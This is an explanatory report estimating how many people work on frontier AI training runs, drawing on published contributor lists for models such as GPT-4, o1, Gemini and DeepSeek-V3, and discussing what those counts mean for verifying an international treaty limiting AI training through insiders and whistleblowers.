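# How many people it takes to train a frontier AI model, and how many of them know what they are building

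## What work goes into a frontier training run, and why count the people?

A frontier training run trains an AI model at or near the largest scale and highest capability of its time, from the first pass over raw text to the finished model. Most such models are large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A laboratory tunes these parameters by making the program predict the next fragment of a text trillions of times on thousands of specialised chips. Companies in the United States and China carry out most of these runs. A recent one produced GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. According to the Axios article *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said the run was its largest so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI training) at a site in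 Texas.

The people behind a training run are harder to count than the chips. Some work on it for a year and others for a week, some never learn which model their work went into, and many work for other companies. The count is useful because governments may one day agree to limit AI training, and several proposals for policing such an agreement rely on insiders to reveal hidden runs.

### The stages of a run

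Frontier laboratories publish little about their daily work, so a smaller and more open model is a better guide. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a 32-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, released with its data, code and training logs. The training cluster had 1,024 GPUs, about a hundredth as many as the cluster for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the kinds of work are similar. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and the Olmo 3 project also names the first two.

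Work starts with data. Data engineers gather web pages, computer code and scientific papers, turn them into plain text, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each source to use in training. For Olmo 3, they assembled 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and drew from it a training mix of about 6 trillion. They also wrote new software to find duplicates in that much text. It is hard to say how long this stage lasts, because a dataset can be reused for later models. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which explains how the company trained a 3-billion-parameter model called SmolLM3, describes tests on a text collection that the company had already built for an earlier model. Whether the people who built that collection count as having worked on SmolLM3 depends on the definition, and every count of this kind has the same problem.

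Alongside the data work, researchers run small experiments. They change one thing (such as the mix of sources or a detail of the model's design), train a small model for a day or two, and keep the change if the results improve. The Olmo 3 team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the large one. Hugging Face ran more than 100 such tests for SmolLM3 over roughly four weeks of a project that lasted about three months. The tests and debugging used 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. Researchers therefore contribute a good part of the expertise behind a model before the main run begins, and this stage can leave very little physical trace. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports an estimate that developers found around half of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and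 DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips.

Pre-training comes next. It is the first and usually longest stage of training itself, in which the model learns to predict text. For Olmo 3 it took about 47 days. The first nine and a half days used 512 GPUs, the next 35 used all 1,024, and two short further phases on selected data and long documents took up the rest. This stage is mostly automated. Infrastructure engineers restart the run when hardware fails and try to keep the chips busy, while a few researchers watch the error rate and decide whether something has gone wrong. The team at Hugging Face restarted its run after a trillion tokens because of a problem.

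Hugging Face thinks that the main pre-training tasks need only "a handful of people", and that two or three could probably pre-train a model like Meta's Llama 3 today. This is the opinion of practitioners whose own run used 384 GPUs. It assumes mature software, a finished recipe and a data centre that other people built and maintain, and it covers only pre-training. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that the most expensive stage needs the most people.

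Post-training shapes the model's behaviour. Researchers first train it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for responses that pass some check. Post-training Olmo 3 took about nine days. Unlike in pre-training, researchers repeat each step with different settings and compare the results. For Olmo 3's first step, they ran four versions side by side, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Some of its example answers came from other models. Commercial laboratories also buy examples and ratings from annotation contractors, who usually work for outside firms, can outnumber the researchers, and seldom appear in lists of contributors.

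Teams evaluate the model throughout this work. The Olmo 3 team built its own tests to guide decisions during development, and stopped between stages to test the model. A frontier laboratory also has safety and security staff who look for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI describes running a simulation on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and counting how often the model did something worth flagging.

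After release, a model also needs people who had no part in training it, such as product engineers, lawyers, sales staff and server operators, for as long as it is offered to users. Training may also continue. After the Allen Institute released Olmo 3, its researchers ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1.

Olmo 3 took about 56 days from the start of pre-training to the evaluation of the first finished model. Ettinger and colleagues note that this was mostly the time needed to apply a recipe they already had, and that new research ideas could lengthen it substantially. Anyone who counts only the people active during those 56 days will miss much of the data work and nearly all of the early experiments.

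### Three ways to count

Published figures come in three units, and much of the disagreement between them disappears once the units are clear.

A *named contributor* is anyone listed as an author or contributor in a model's technical report. The laboratory decides whom to list. Someone who led the project for a year counts the same as someone who fixed a data problem in an afternoon.

*Headcount* is the number of people a company employs on a given date, in all functions unless a source states otherwise. It includes receptionists and people working on other models, but excludes contractors, cloud providers' employees and anyone who left before that date.

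A *person-year* is the amount of work one person does in a year of full-time work. Two people who each spend six months on a model together contribute one person-year, as do four who each spend a quarter of their time on it for a year. This unit makes part-time and short contributions comparable, but outsiders can rarely calculate it because they would need to know how staff spent their time.

These three numbers can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company with 300 employees trains a model over twelve months, and its technical report names 80 people. Twenty of them work on the model full time all year. Another twenty work on it full time for six months, and the remaining forty spend a quarter of their time on it throughout the year.

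| Unit | How it adds up (invented figures) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Everyone the company employs on the release date | 300 |
| Named contributors | 20 + 20 + 40 | 80 |
| Person-years | 20 × 1 + 20 × ½ + 40 × ¼ | 40 |

All three answers are correct. The example also includes a fourth number, the twenty people who did nothing else. They are the core team, the people whose main job for months is training one model. If the company had also hired 500 annotation contractors, they would not have appeared in a count using any of the three units.

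Person-years can be misleading when the question is secrecy. Forty person-years might mean forty people working for a year or 480 people working for a month each. The work is the same, but the second project has twelve times as many people who could talk about it.

### Why the number matters

An agreement to limit AI training needs a way to check that the parties comply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, and the total measures the scale of a run. Most of the draft's checks concern chips, which are expensive, specialised and hard to do without, but a government determined to cheat would try to hide its chips as well. The threshold is also low. Olmo 3's pre-training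 took about 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 32 billion parameters × 5.5 trillion tokens), by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, so inspectors would have to find projects the size of Olmo 3 as well as projects the size of Astra.

Staff provide a second way to check on AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes several layers of checks that work through staff, including whistleblower programmes. All of them rely on the fact that a large group is hard to get to collude without a leak. Based on the contributor lists of three models, the paper estimates that large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people. The idea has a history in arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that whistleblowers, spies and careless accomplices can reveal a great deal about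 secret violations. Scher puts whistleblowers first among his mechanisms for finding covert AI projects.

The more people know about a covert run, the more likely it is that someone will reveal it. Suppose that each person who knows has the same chance *p* of revealing it, independently of the others. With *n* such people, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, the three answers in the invented example give very different chances of exposure: 33 per cent for forty people, 55 per cent for eighty and 95 per cent for three hundred. The figure for *p* is only an assumption, but under it a run known to forty people would probably stay secret, while one known to three hundred almost certainly would not.

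### Knowing that, how much, and what for

"People who know" is too loose here, because a person may know that a run exists, how large it is, or what it is for without knowing the other two.

Suppose a state had carried out the Olmo 3 project in secret. A technician who replaces failed chips knows that a hall of a thousand GPUs has been busy for seven weeks. That is close to knowing the scale of the run, but the technician may not know whether the machines are training a language model or forecasting the weather. An engineer who converts academic papers into plain text can guess that the project is building a language model, but may never learn how many chips it will use. A researcher who joins for post-training sees jobs that use 256 GPUs for a day and a half. She can tell how large the model is, but perhaps not how much text it was trained on, and the total computation depends on both. Perhaps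 none of the three knows what the government wants the model for.

What an insider needs to know to expose a violation depends on the rule. If developers must declare every large run, the insider only needs to know that an undeclared one exists. If the rule sets a limit in FLOP, the insider needs to know how much compute the run uses. If the rule bans training for a particular purpose, such as designing weapons, only people who know the run's purpose can expose a violation directly.

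An insider can also be useful without suspecting anything. Baker and colleagues observe that employees unaware of any violation may still know facts that contradict what their employer has declared. The technician in the example might assume that the government had reported the hall to inspectors. If it had declared only half of the hall's chips, his honest answer to a routine question would reveal the gap.

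None of this settles whether anyone who knows would speak, and researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider them likely to be effective and point to their strong precedent. Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how loyal the accomplices are as well as how many there are. The more cautious view seems right for a covert run by a state. Its organisers would choose people for their loyalty, watch them, and tell each person only what their task required (compartmentalisation). They could also hand some of the work to AI systems and so need fewer people.

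The arithmetic above depends heavily on each person's chance of speaking. If careful selection and fear of punishment cut that chance from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance of exposure with three hundred insiders is 26 per cent, lower than with forty ordinary employees. The assumption that people decide independently may also be wrong, since colleagues who share a loyalty or a fear are likely to keep quiet together. Baker and colleagues concede that a state might keep its accomplices compartmentalised and loyal enough that all of them would lie.

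## What does a contributor list measure?

Baker and colleagues based their estimate of hundreds of people on the contributor lists of three models. Outsiders have few other sources on who worked on a model. A laboratory publishes such a list, at the end of a technical report or on its website, to give credit. Outsiders can't check it against a payroll or time sheets, so its length is useful only to someone who knows whom the laboratory chose to include.

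### How a name gets onto a list

Laboratories usually don't publish their rule for choosing which names to list. OpenAI's list for its reasoning model o1, DeepSeek's for DeepSeek-V3 and Google's for Gemini 2.5 each include a note on the order of the names, but none specifies the minimum amount of work required to be listed, so readers have to infer what they can from the layout.

The most informative contributor lists state each person's task. Google's *Gemini* (2023), the report on the first Gemini models, starts its list with 34 leads and states what each of them led. Four people jointly led infrastructure, and another four led the codebase and the splitting of work across chips. The list also has leads for data, safety and evaluation, one for product and five for operations, and a separate heading for the leads of the Gemini app. These labels at least let a reader who is interested only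 in the people behind the training see whom to leave out.

Google had dropped this layout by 2025. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists everyone under one heading, "Contributors", with no tiers or tasks. Google co-founder Sergey Brin is listed without any mark of his position. Google describes the order as random, but the initials of the first 43 people's first names spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash". The machine learning researcher David Ha noticed the message, and Ars Technica reported it in July 2025 in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. In much of science the first author did most of the work, but the first person on this list had to have a first name beginning with G to fit the message.

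The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, groups people by function into research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance. It lists names alphabetically within each group and uses an asterisk to mark the ten people who had left the team. OpenAI grouped o1's contributors by both tier and task, with 21 people under "foundational contributors", 7 under leadership, 47 under "core contributors" and 93 under "contributors", followed by programme managers, executives and several safety teams.

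| List | How the laboratory grouped people | Order or marks |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemini*, December 2023 | Leads with a named task | Separate heading for the app's leads |
| OpenAI's o1 page | Tiers for research, tasks for safety | Alphabetical |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, December 2024 | Function | Alphabetical, asterisk for people who had left |
| *Gemini 2.5*, July 2025 | One group | "Random", after a 43-name message |

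Similar labels may not mean the same thing at different companies. The foundational and core tiers make up 68 of the 168 people (40 per cent) in o1's four main research groups. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, DeepSeek called 18 of 194 people (9 per cent) core contributors, according to *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study of the people behind DeepSeek's first five reports. OpenAI may have had a larger core team or used the word "core" more freely, and we can't tell which from the lists.

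A company can also change its rule for who counts as an author, which can make its team seem to grow. DeepSeek's first report, in January 2024, had 86 authors. It also named 53 people from the annotation, business, compliance and design teams without making them authors. Four months later, in the report on DeepSeek-V2, the company counted annotators and business staff as authors, and the total rose to 156. Zegart and Johnston found that 40 of the 53 became authors of at least one later report. If DeepSeek had counted all 53 as authors from the start, its first list would have had 139 names, and the increase over those four months would have been about 12 per cent instead of 81 per cent.

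### Why a list can be too long

Laboratories have little reason to keep people who helped only briefly off a contributor list. Adding a name has almost no downside for them, a place on a famous paper helps a researcher's career, and leaving out a colleague causes bad feeling. One reader commented under the Slashdot article that naming everyone is probably easier than finding out who did which job.

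Some people on a contributor list worked on the release and had little to do with the training. DeepSeek-V3's list has 18 names under business and compliance, and Google's leads for product and for the Gemini app presumably worked mostly on what users would see. A covert run would need few such people, so even an accurate list from an open project overstates the staff a secret one would need.

A list may also cover more than one model. The *Gemini 2.5* report describes four (2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite), and in its acknowledgements Google credits "over 3000 individuals" with the development of Gemini as a whole. Ars Technica counted 3,295 names in July 2025. Readers can't tell from the report how many of these people worked on 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the four, so the total shouldn't be used as the headcount for a single training run.

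Inherited work also makes it unclear who counts as a contributor. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, so the people who pre-trained V3 contributed to R1 even if they did no new work on it, and R1's list could reasonably include them or leave them out. Adding up lists counts many people more than once. By Zegart and Johnston's figures, DeepSeek's first five reports list 678 authors in total, but only 223 different people. Each person appears about three times on average, and 31 people are on all five lists.

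Some lists also name the same person more than once. OpenAI's o1 page has 256 entries for about 235 people, because some researchers appear again under safety or leadership, and one person seems to appear under two spellings. DeepSeek listed two people twice in the V3 report. These errors are small and can be fixed by removing the duplicates.

A mismatch between the list and the other figures in the same report is harder to correct for. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which covers only the official run, not earlier research and experiments. The list almost certainly includes people who did that earlier work, since ten of those named had already left. Dividing the cost by the number of people, or comparing it with their salaries, would therefore combine figures that cover different work.

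### Why a list can be too short

The o1 page thanks many contributors without naming them. Below the list of names, OpenAI thanks all its other employees, including those in finance, law, recruiting and human resources, and states that "everyone at OpenAI has contributed to o1". It also thanks Microsoft, especially its cloud division Azure, for designing and managing the infrastructure used in training, Microsoft's Bing and safety teams for helping with deployment, and outside experts for attacking early versions of the model to find weaknesses. Depending on which acknowledgements one counts, the contributors are about 235 people, everyone at OpenAI, or everyone at OpenAI and an unknown part of Microsoft.

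The sentence about all employees is a courtesy, and few people would count a recruiter as one of the makers of o1. A count taken from the o1 page leaves out all of Azure's staff, which matters more because the training could not have happened without the machines they managed. Like the technician in the Olmo 3 example, they may also know roughly how large a run is.

A contributor list may leave out the people who run the machines, even where a company owns its data centres. Google trained the Gemini 2.5 models on its own chips, in groups of 8,960 spread across several data centres, and hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Software handled most interruptions by continuing on fewer chips, usually after a delay of tens of seconds, but people still have to replace broken parts. Google includes "operations staff" among the 3,000 individuals it lists, but it gives no tasks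 beside the names, so a reader cannot tell whether that means technicians in the data centres or managers who kept the project on schedule. Security staff are also hard to identify. Google mentions security among the areas people worked on, while OpenAI's page has no heading for the staff who guard its systems and models.

Most of the o1 page falls under two headings, "Reasoning Research" and "Reasoning Technical Safety". It has no heading for pre-training or data collection. Some of the people who did that work may be in the research tiers, but others could be missing because OpenAI had to decide where the o1 project began. The choice of starting point also makes other lists too long when they include inherited work.

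Contributor lists can also leave out annotation contractors. DeepSeek named 31 annotators for V3, but Google's total covers only individuals "across Google", which seems to exclude anyone employed by an outside firm, and the o1 page has no group for annotators.

Laboratories also have a reason to hide people they want to keep, since a rival's recruiters can use a list of names and tasks to find them. Zegart and Johnston needed only DeepSeek's reports and a public database of publications to work out where 201 of its authors had studied or worked. Another reader of the Slashdot article recalls, without giving a source, that software companies printed credits in the 1980s and stopped because competitors poached the people named in them. It is hard to tell how often the same fear shortens the lists for AI models, since the lists don't show who was left out. Google's move from named tasks to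 one long list would make a recruiter's job harder, though Google has not given that as its reason.

A published contributor list includes business and product staff whom a covert training run could do without, and it often omits cluster operators whom the run would need. Even if these errors happened to offset each other and the total was about right, the list would still be wrong about which people the run needs.

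### When one model has two lists

Most of these reports are on arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers and can later replace them with revised versions, so the number of contributors can change between versions. Google posted the first version of *Gemini 2.5* on 7 July 2025 and the sixth by December. The sixth still starts with the 43 names that spell the message, but Ars Technica's figure of 3,295 dates from July and may not match it. Google's own phrase, "over 3000", would still be true if the company added or removed dozens of people.

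Contributor lists can differ even within one release. Zegart and Johnston compared the names in the PDF of the DeepSeek-R1 report with those in its arXiv entry, which the submitter types in separately. The PDF lists 194 different people. The arXiv entry lists 197 names, but two are repeats, which leaves 195 people. Five people appear only in the arXiv entry and four only in the PDF, so the two lists together name 199 people, although Zegart and Johnston give 200 in their table and 201 in the note beneath it.

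The V3 report, which DeepSeek published a month earlier, marks people who have left with an asterisk. All five people listed only in the arXiv entry have one. DeepSeek may have reused an older list for the arXiv entry and removed former staff from the PDF, but that can't be the whole explanation, because one of the four people listed only in the PDF also has an asterisk.

A difference of this size hardly matters for an estimate, but the choice of document can matter more. OpenAI's web page for o1 lists about 235 people, while Zegart and Johnston count 265 authors on the o1 system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model. Both could be correct counts of the contributors to o1, even though they differ by about 30 people.

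### The comparison with physics

Some scientific papers listed thousands of authors before Google's did. Ars Technica compared Google's list with the one in a 2015 paper by teams at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. That paper had 5,154 authors, and 24 of its 33 pages contained only names and institutions.

Authorship in such collaborations depends on membership. A physicist typically qualifies by doing a set amount of shared work, such as calibrating a detector or maintaining its software, and then signs the collaboration's papers by default, including those she had no part in writing. The author list is therefore a poor guide to who wrote a particular paper but a much better guide to how many people have qualified as members, because the rule is set in advance and applies to everyone.

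Lists for AI models have no such common rule. They also differ from physics lists in how they treat the people who run the equipment. A Slashdot commenter who writes as a particle physicist says the physics lists are long because it takes many people to build and run a detector 14 storeys tall and to write the millions of lines of code that analyse its data. The people who make the instrument work are listed as authors. The nearest equivalent for a frontier model is the data centre, and the o1 page gives the people who managed OpenAI's only a sentence of thanks. If OpenAI had followed the physicists' practice, its list would have included the Azure engineers and perhaps fewer executives.

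### From names to person-years

A list with tiers allows a rough conversion into person-years, by the same sum as for the invented company. Here *n* is the number of people in a tier, *s* the share of their time that they gave to the model, and *T* the length of the project in years:

person-years = *T* × (*n*₁*s*₁ + *n*₂*s*₂ + …)

The o1 page gives *n* but not *s* or *T*, so the shares below and the project length of one year are assumptions. The calculation covers only the four main research groups.

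| Group | People | Low share | Middle share | High share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational contributors | 21 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Leadership | 7 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Core contributors | 47 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Contributors | 93 | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| **Person-years** | **168 people** | **46** | **83** | **122** |

The middle column totals 21 + 3.5 + 35.25 + 23.25 = 83. None of the three sets of shares is absurd, yet the highest total is more than two and a half times the lowest. Much of the uncertainty comes from the 93 contributors in the bottom tier. Raising their share from 5 to 50 per cent, while keeping everyone else at the middle share, raises the total from 64 to 106.

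The length of the project matters as much. If the work took six months, the low estimate falls to 23 person-years, and if it took eighteen, the high estimate rises to 182, so the same 168 names could represent amounts of work that differ by a factor of eight. The other 67 or so people on the page, mostly safety staff and executives, would add about 34 person-years for each year of the project if they gave half their time. Microsoft's engineers would also add to the total, but the page doesn't give enough information to estimate how much.

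The Gemini 2.5 list has no tiers, so the share of working time can only be guessed as one average for everybody. Google's 3,295 names come to about 165 person-years for each year of work if that average is 5 per cent, and about 1,650 if it is 50 per cent. The lower figure is below the highest estimate for o1, even though Google's list has almost twenty times as many names as the 168 in the o1 calculation.

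## How many people do the published reports name?

Most of the technical reports on leading models since 2023 name between about 190 and 420 people. Google's lists are much longer, with 1,350 names for the first Gemini models and 3,295 for Gemini 2.5. Microsoft AI's 2026 report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 names nobody.

| Model | Date of report | People named | Breakdown | Training compute (FLOP) |
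|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 280 | 68 in pre-training, 137 in training of any kind | not published |
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | 1,350 | includes 34 leads with named tasks | not published |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 417 | total only | not published |
| o1 | 2024 | about 235 | 168 in the four main research groups | not published |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 197 | 150 research and engineering, 31 annotation, 18 business (two people appear twice) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
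| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 194 | 18 core, 176 other | not calculated (built on V3) |
| Gemini 2.5 | July 2025 | 3,295 | one group | not published |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 263 | apparently 212 research and engineering, 27 annotation, 24 business | not calculated |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | about 350 | one group | not calculated |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | none | none | 7.0 × 10²⁴ |

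The totals for Gemini 1.0, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 come from Ars Technica, and the figures for R1 come from Zegart and Johnston. The other totals come from counting each list and leaving out obvious duplicates. The names for DeepSeek-V3.2 and for Nemotron 3, a family of open models from the chip company Nvidia, come from Microsoft AI's bibliography, which includes the full author lists of several other developers' reports.

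Ars Technica gives 260 people for o1, between the counts from OpenAI's web page and the system card. Choosing among the three makes little difference here.

The compute figures use the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 and MAI-Thinking-1 are both mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the calculation counts only those active parameters. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of recent language models, reports that DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its total is therefore 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. MAI-Thinking-1 has 34.7 billion active parameters and was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.0 × 10²⁴. Neither total includes the later reinforcement learning.

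### Recounting DeepSeek's lists

The usual breakdown for DeepSeek-V3 doesn't add up. Zegart and Johnston count 197 people, with 148 in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation and 17 in business and compliance. Those groups total 195, but they should total 199 because two people belong to two groups each.

The list in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* has 199 entries: 150 in research and engineering, 31 in annotation and 18 in business and compliance. Two people appear twice, one under research and business and the other under research and annotation, so Zegart and Johnston's total of 197 people is right. Leaving these two out of every group gives 148, 30 and 17, so Zegart and Johnston probably included only people with a single role in their groups.

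The list for V3.2 has no headings in the form that Microsoft AI prints, but its names run through the alphabet three times. The first run has 212 names. The second has 27, all of whom DeepSeek had listed as annotators for V3, and the third has 24, of whom 16 had been in V3's business group. DeepSeek almost certainly kept the three groups from V3 in the same order.

If so, the research and engineering group grew by 41 per cent in a year, from 150 names to 212. (One name appears twice among the 212, though it may belong to two people.) The annotation group shrank from 31 to 27 and gained nobody. Of the four people no longer in it, three are now listed in the business group and the fourth only among the researchers. A company that relied more on annotators each year would presumably have added some, unless it hired them through outside firms and left them off the list.

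### How many people pre-trained GPT-4?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the oldest report in the table. Its list of contributors is the most useful because it sorts people by task and lets one person appear under several tasks. OpenAI also credits an employee with "authorship & credit attribution", so someone was responsible for getting the list right.

The pre-training part of the list has 125 entries under seven headings, but only 68 different people, or 24 per cent of the 280. Eighteen of the 68 are core contributors, each with a stated responsibility. One led work on the supercomputer and another on throughput (how fast the cluster processes the training text). Others led work on uptime, hardware correctness, and finding and processing data.

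About half of the 68 people kept the machines and the training run going. OpenAI lists 25 under the headings for scaling the cluster, checking the hardware and the software that spreads training across the cluster. It lists 24 under "training run babysitting", which means watching the run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Sixteen people are in both groups, so the total is 33.

Judging by the pre-training headings, another 27 people worked only on data. Two people on the data list also appear under "legal", presumably because they advised on what data OpenAI could use, and another led programme management for the release. The last eight worked only on optimisation and architecture, which covers the model's design and the method for adjusting its parameters.

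Fifteen of the 18 core contributors are also listed under "babysitting", the job of monitoring the training run. The people who monitored it included the leads for infrastructure, throughput and hardware, so the group that knew the run best was smaller than the number of job titles suggests.

OpenAI lists two additions to the model, long context (handling long documents) and vision, under separate headings. These add 19 more people, for a total of 87. The reinforcement learning and alignment section, which covers most of post-training, lists 71 people, 21 of whom are already among the 87. In total, 137 people had some part in training GPT-4 in the broad sense.

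The other 143 or so people, just over half of the list, appear only under evaluation, deployment and support. They include people who tested the model for dangerous knowledge, built the website, set prices and talked to journalists. A hidden project would still need some of the evaluators, because their test results help guide the training.

GPT-4 also involved more than one big training job. Nine people monitored the training of the vision system, and the reinforcement learning section lists twelve under "flagship training runs". Together with the 24 who monitored pre-training, that makes 38 people, counting each person once. Only one of them worked on all three.

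These figures help test Hugging Face's opinion that a handful of people can handle the main pre-training tasks. OpenAI credited 24 people just for watching GPT-4's pre-training run. Some of them may have covered only a few nights, since a run needs someone on call at all hours for weeks, and the software was less mature then. Even so, GPT-4's pre-training looks like too much work for three people, at least if they also had to collect the data and get the cluster working.

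The list doesn't cover everyone who knew about GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to attack early versions and thanks 41 of them by name. Four people from outside OpenAI gave the model a simulated bar exam. OpenAI also thanks Microsoft's Azure staff as a group, as it does for o1, without saying how many there were. Four of the core contributors on reinforcement learning led or managed the collection of "human data", but the outside workers who presumably wrote and rated much of it are not on the list.

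### Can other lists be split the same way?

No other list in the table separates pre-training from the rest. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides its names into core contributors and other contributors, which shows how much people contributed but not whether they worked on the cluster, the data or the chatbot's behaviour. The first *Gemini* report gives tasks only for the leads, who are about 2.5 per cent of the 1,350, and OpenAI's o1 page has no heading for pre-training.

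GPT-4's proportions are a poor basis for estimating team sizes for other models. If 24 per cent of the people named for Gemini 2.5 had worked on pre-training, as with GPT-4, that would be about 800 people. But the Gemini list covers four models, and the percentage comes from another company two years earlier.

The lists for GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and o1 are closer in size when only broad technical groups are counted. GPT-4's has 137 people in training of all kinds, DeepSeek-V3's has 150 in research and engineering, and o1's has 168 in its four main research groups. These counts differ by 23 per cent, while the full lists, which run from 197 to 280 people, differ by 42 per cent. The groups aren't identical, since DeepSeek's probably includes people who evaluated the model or built the system that serves it to users, and o1's may omit some of the pre-training staff.

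V3.2 breaks the pattern by listing 212 researchers and engineers. DeepSeek may have hired many of the newly listed people, or it may have listed more of its existing staff.

### Does the number of names follow compute?

The table can't directly show how the number of people named relates to compute, because DeepSeek-V3 is the only model in it with both figures. OpenAI and Google publish names without compute, and Microsoft AI does the reverse.

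Comparing lists from the same company removes some of the differences in how companies give credit. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a large language model, had 67 authors. The Gemini 1.0 report had about 20 times as many a year and a half later, and the Gemini 2.5 report had nearly 50 times as many. In the same year as Gemini 2.5, Google published a report on Gemma 3, its family of smaller open models, with about 210 authors. The gap between Gemma and Gemini could reflect bigger projects having longer lists, Google listing everyone who touches its main product, or both. Gemini has an app, a search business and many paying customers around it, and Gemma has much less of this.

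The growth in Nvidia's lists is harder to explain by model size. In 2022, a report by Nvidia and Microsoft on a model with 530 billion parameters named 20 people. Three years later, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 report named about 350. At least six people are on both lists. Total compute probably rose a good deal in that time, but models also had to do more. In 2022 it was enough for a model to predict text well, while developers now also train models to reason, use tools and refuse dangerous requests.

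The Allen Institute named only 39 people for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, which is a fifth of DeepSeek's total for V3. OLMo 2 was a much smaller project but went through the same stages of training.

The number of people named can stay nearly the same even when the computing work is very different. DeepSeek named 197 people for V3 and 194 for R1, although it didn't have to repeat pre-training for R1.

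The number of staff shouldn't rise in proportion to compute. Before its main run, Microsoft AI used a "scaling ladder", a series of models with the same design but increasing size, from 365 million active parameters to 35.6 billion, a factor of about 98. Researchers keep the ratio of training text to parameters constant when they compare sizes, so a model 98 times as large is also trained on 98 times as much text. Training the largest model would therefore take about 98 × 98, or roughly 9,500, times as much compute as training the smallest. It wouldn't take 9,500 times as many people, because most of the code is the same and much of the design work happens on the small models.

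More chips mean more breakdowns. Microsoft AI pre-trained its model on about 8,000 GPUs at one site. It lost 51 hours to failures, restarts and slowdowns, and reports that the run achieved 90 per cent of its ideal speed. If those 51 hours were the missing 10 per cent, the run lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks. Software handled many problems by removing faulty machines, rebooting them and testing them before putting them back. Persistent hardware faults went to maintenance staff at the supplier or the data centre.

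These repair workers are probably the group that grows most directly with the number of chips, but none of the lists has a heading for them. A reader could therefore compare two lists of the same length and miss the one part of the workforce that had grown.

### Does it follow capability?

A model's capability is a worse guide than its compute to how many people its report names. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* describes DeepSeek-V3 as matching or exceeding leading closed models of the time, including GPT-4o, yet OpenAI named 417 people for GPT-4o and DeepSeek named 197 for V3. The match is on test scores, though, and GPT-4o also works with images and speech, which V3 does not. Those extra abilities may account for many of OpenAI's names, just as vision and long context added 19 people to GPT-4's pre-training group.

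OpenAI's lists don't get longer with each better model either. They name about 280 people for GPT-4, 417 for GPT-4o and about 235 for o1, which was much better at mathematics and science problems than the other two. The o1 page has gaps, so the drop doesn't show that OpenAI needed fewer people to build a better model.

The number of names seems to depend more on the breadth of the project and the company's habits in giving credit than on compute or capability. An inspector therefore can't infer from a list of 200 names that a run was small, or assume that a project training a model ten times as large has ten times as many people who could report it.

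The weak link between headcount and compute also matters for the treaty threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times that much compute, with 150 researchers and engineers, and MAI-Thinking-1 used about seven times as much. A government trying to hide a run of this size would find a larger cluster harder to conceal, but the extra scale wouldn't by itself force it to tell many more researchers.

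### Which laboratories have stopped naming people?

Microsoft AI signed its 109-page report on MAI-Thinking-1 as "The Microsoft AI Team", with a shared email address and no list of contributors. Four years earlier, Microsoft researchers had put their names on the report about the 530-billion-parameter model they built with Nvidia.

Microsoft AI gives many other details, including how many GPUs it used, where most of the training took place (Phoenix, Arizona), how much text it used from each kind of source and how many hours it lost to faults. It also mentions the safety researchers, outside annotators, separate Microsoft team and outside companies that attacked the model, and the Azure staff who helped prepare the machines. But a reader can't tell whether the project took 100 people or 1,000.

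The evidence on other companies is mixed. The version of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card posted to arXiv in January 2026 still lists authors by name. Microsoft AI's bibliography lists everyone credited for Google's Gemma 3 but only "Gemma Team" for Gemma 4, released in 2026. However, the Gemma 4 document is a model card, a shorter kind of publication that often has no listed authors.

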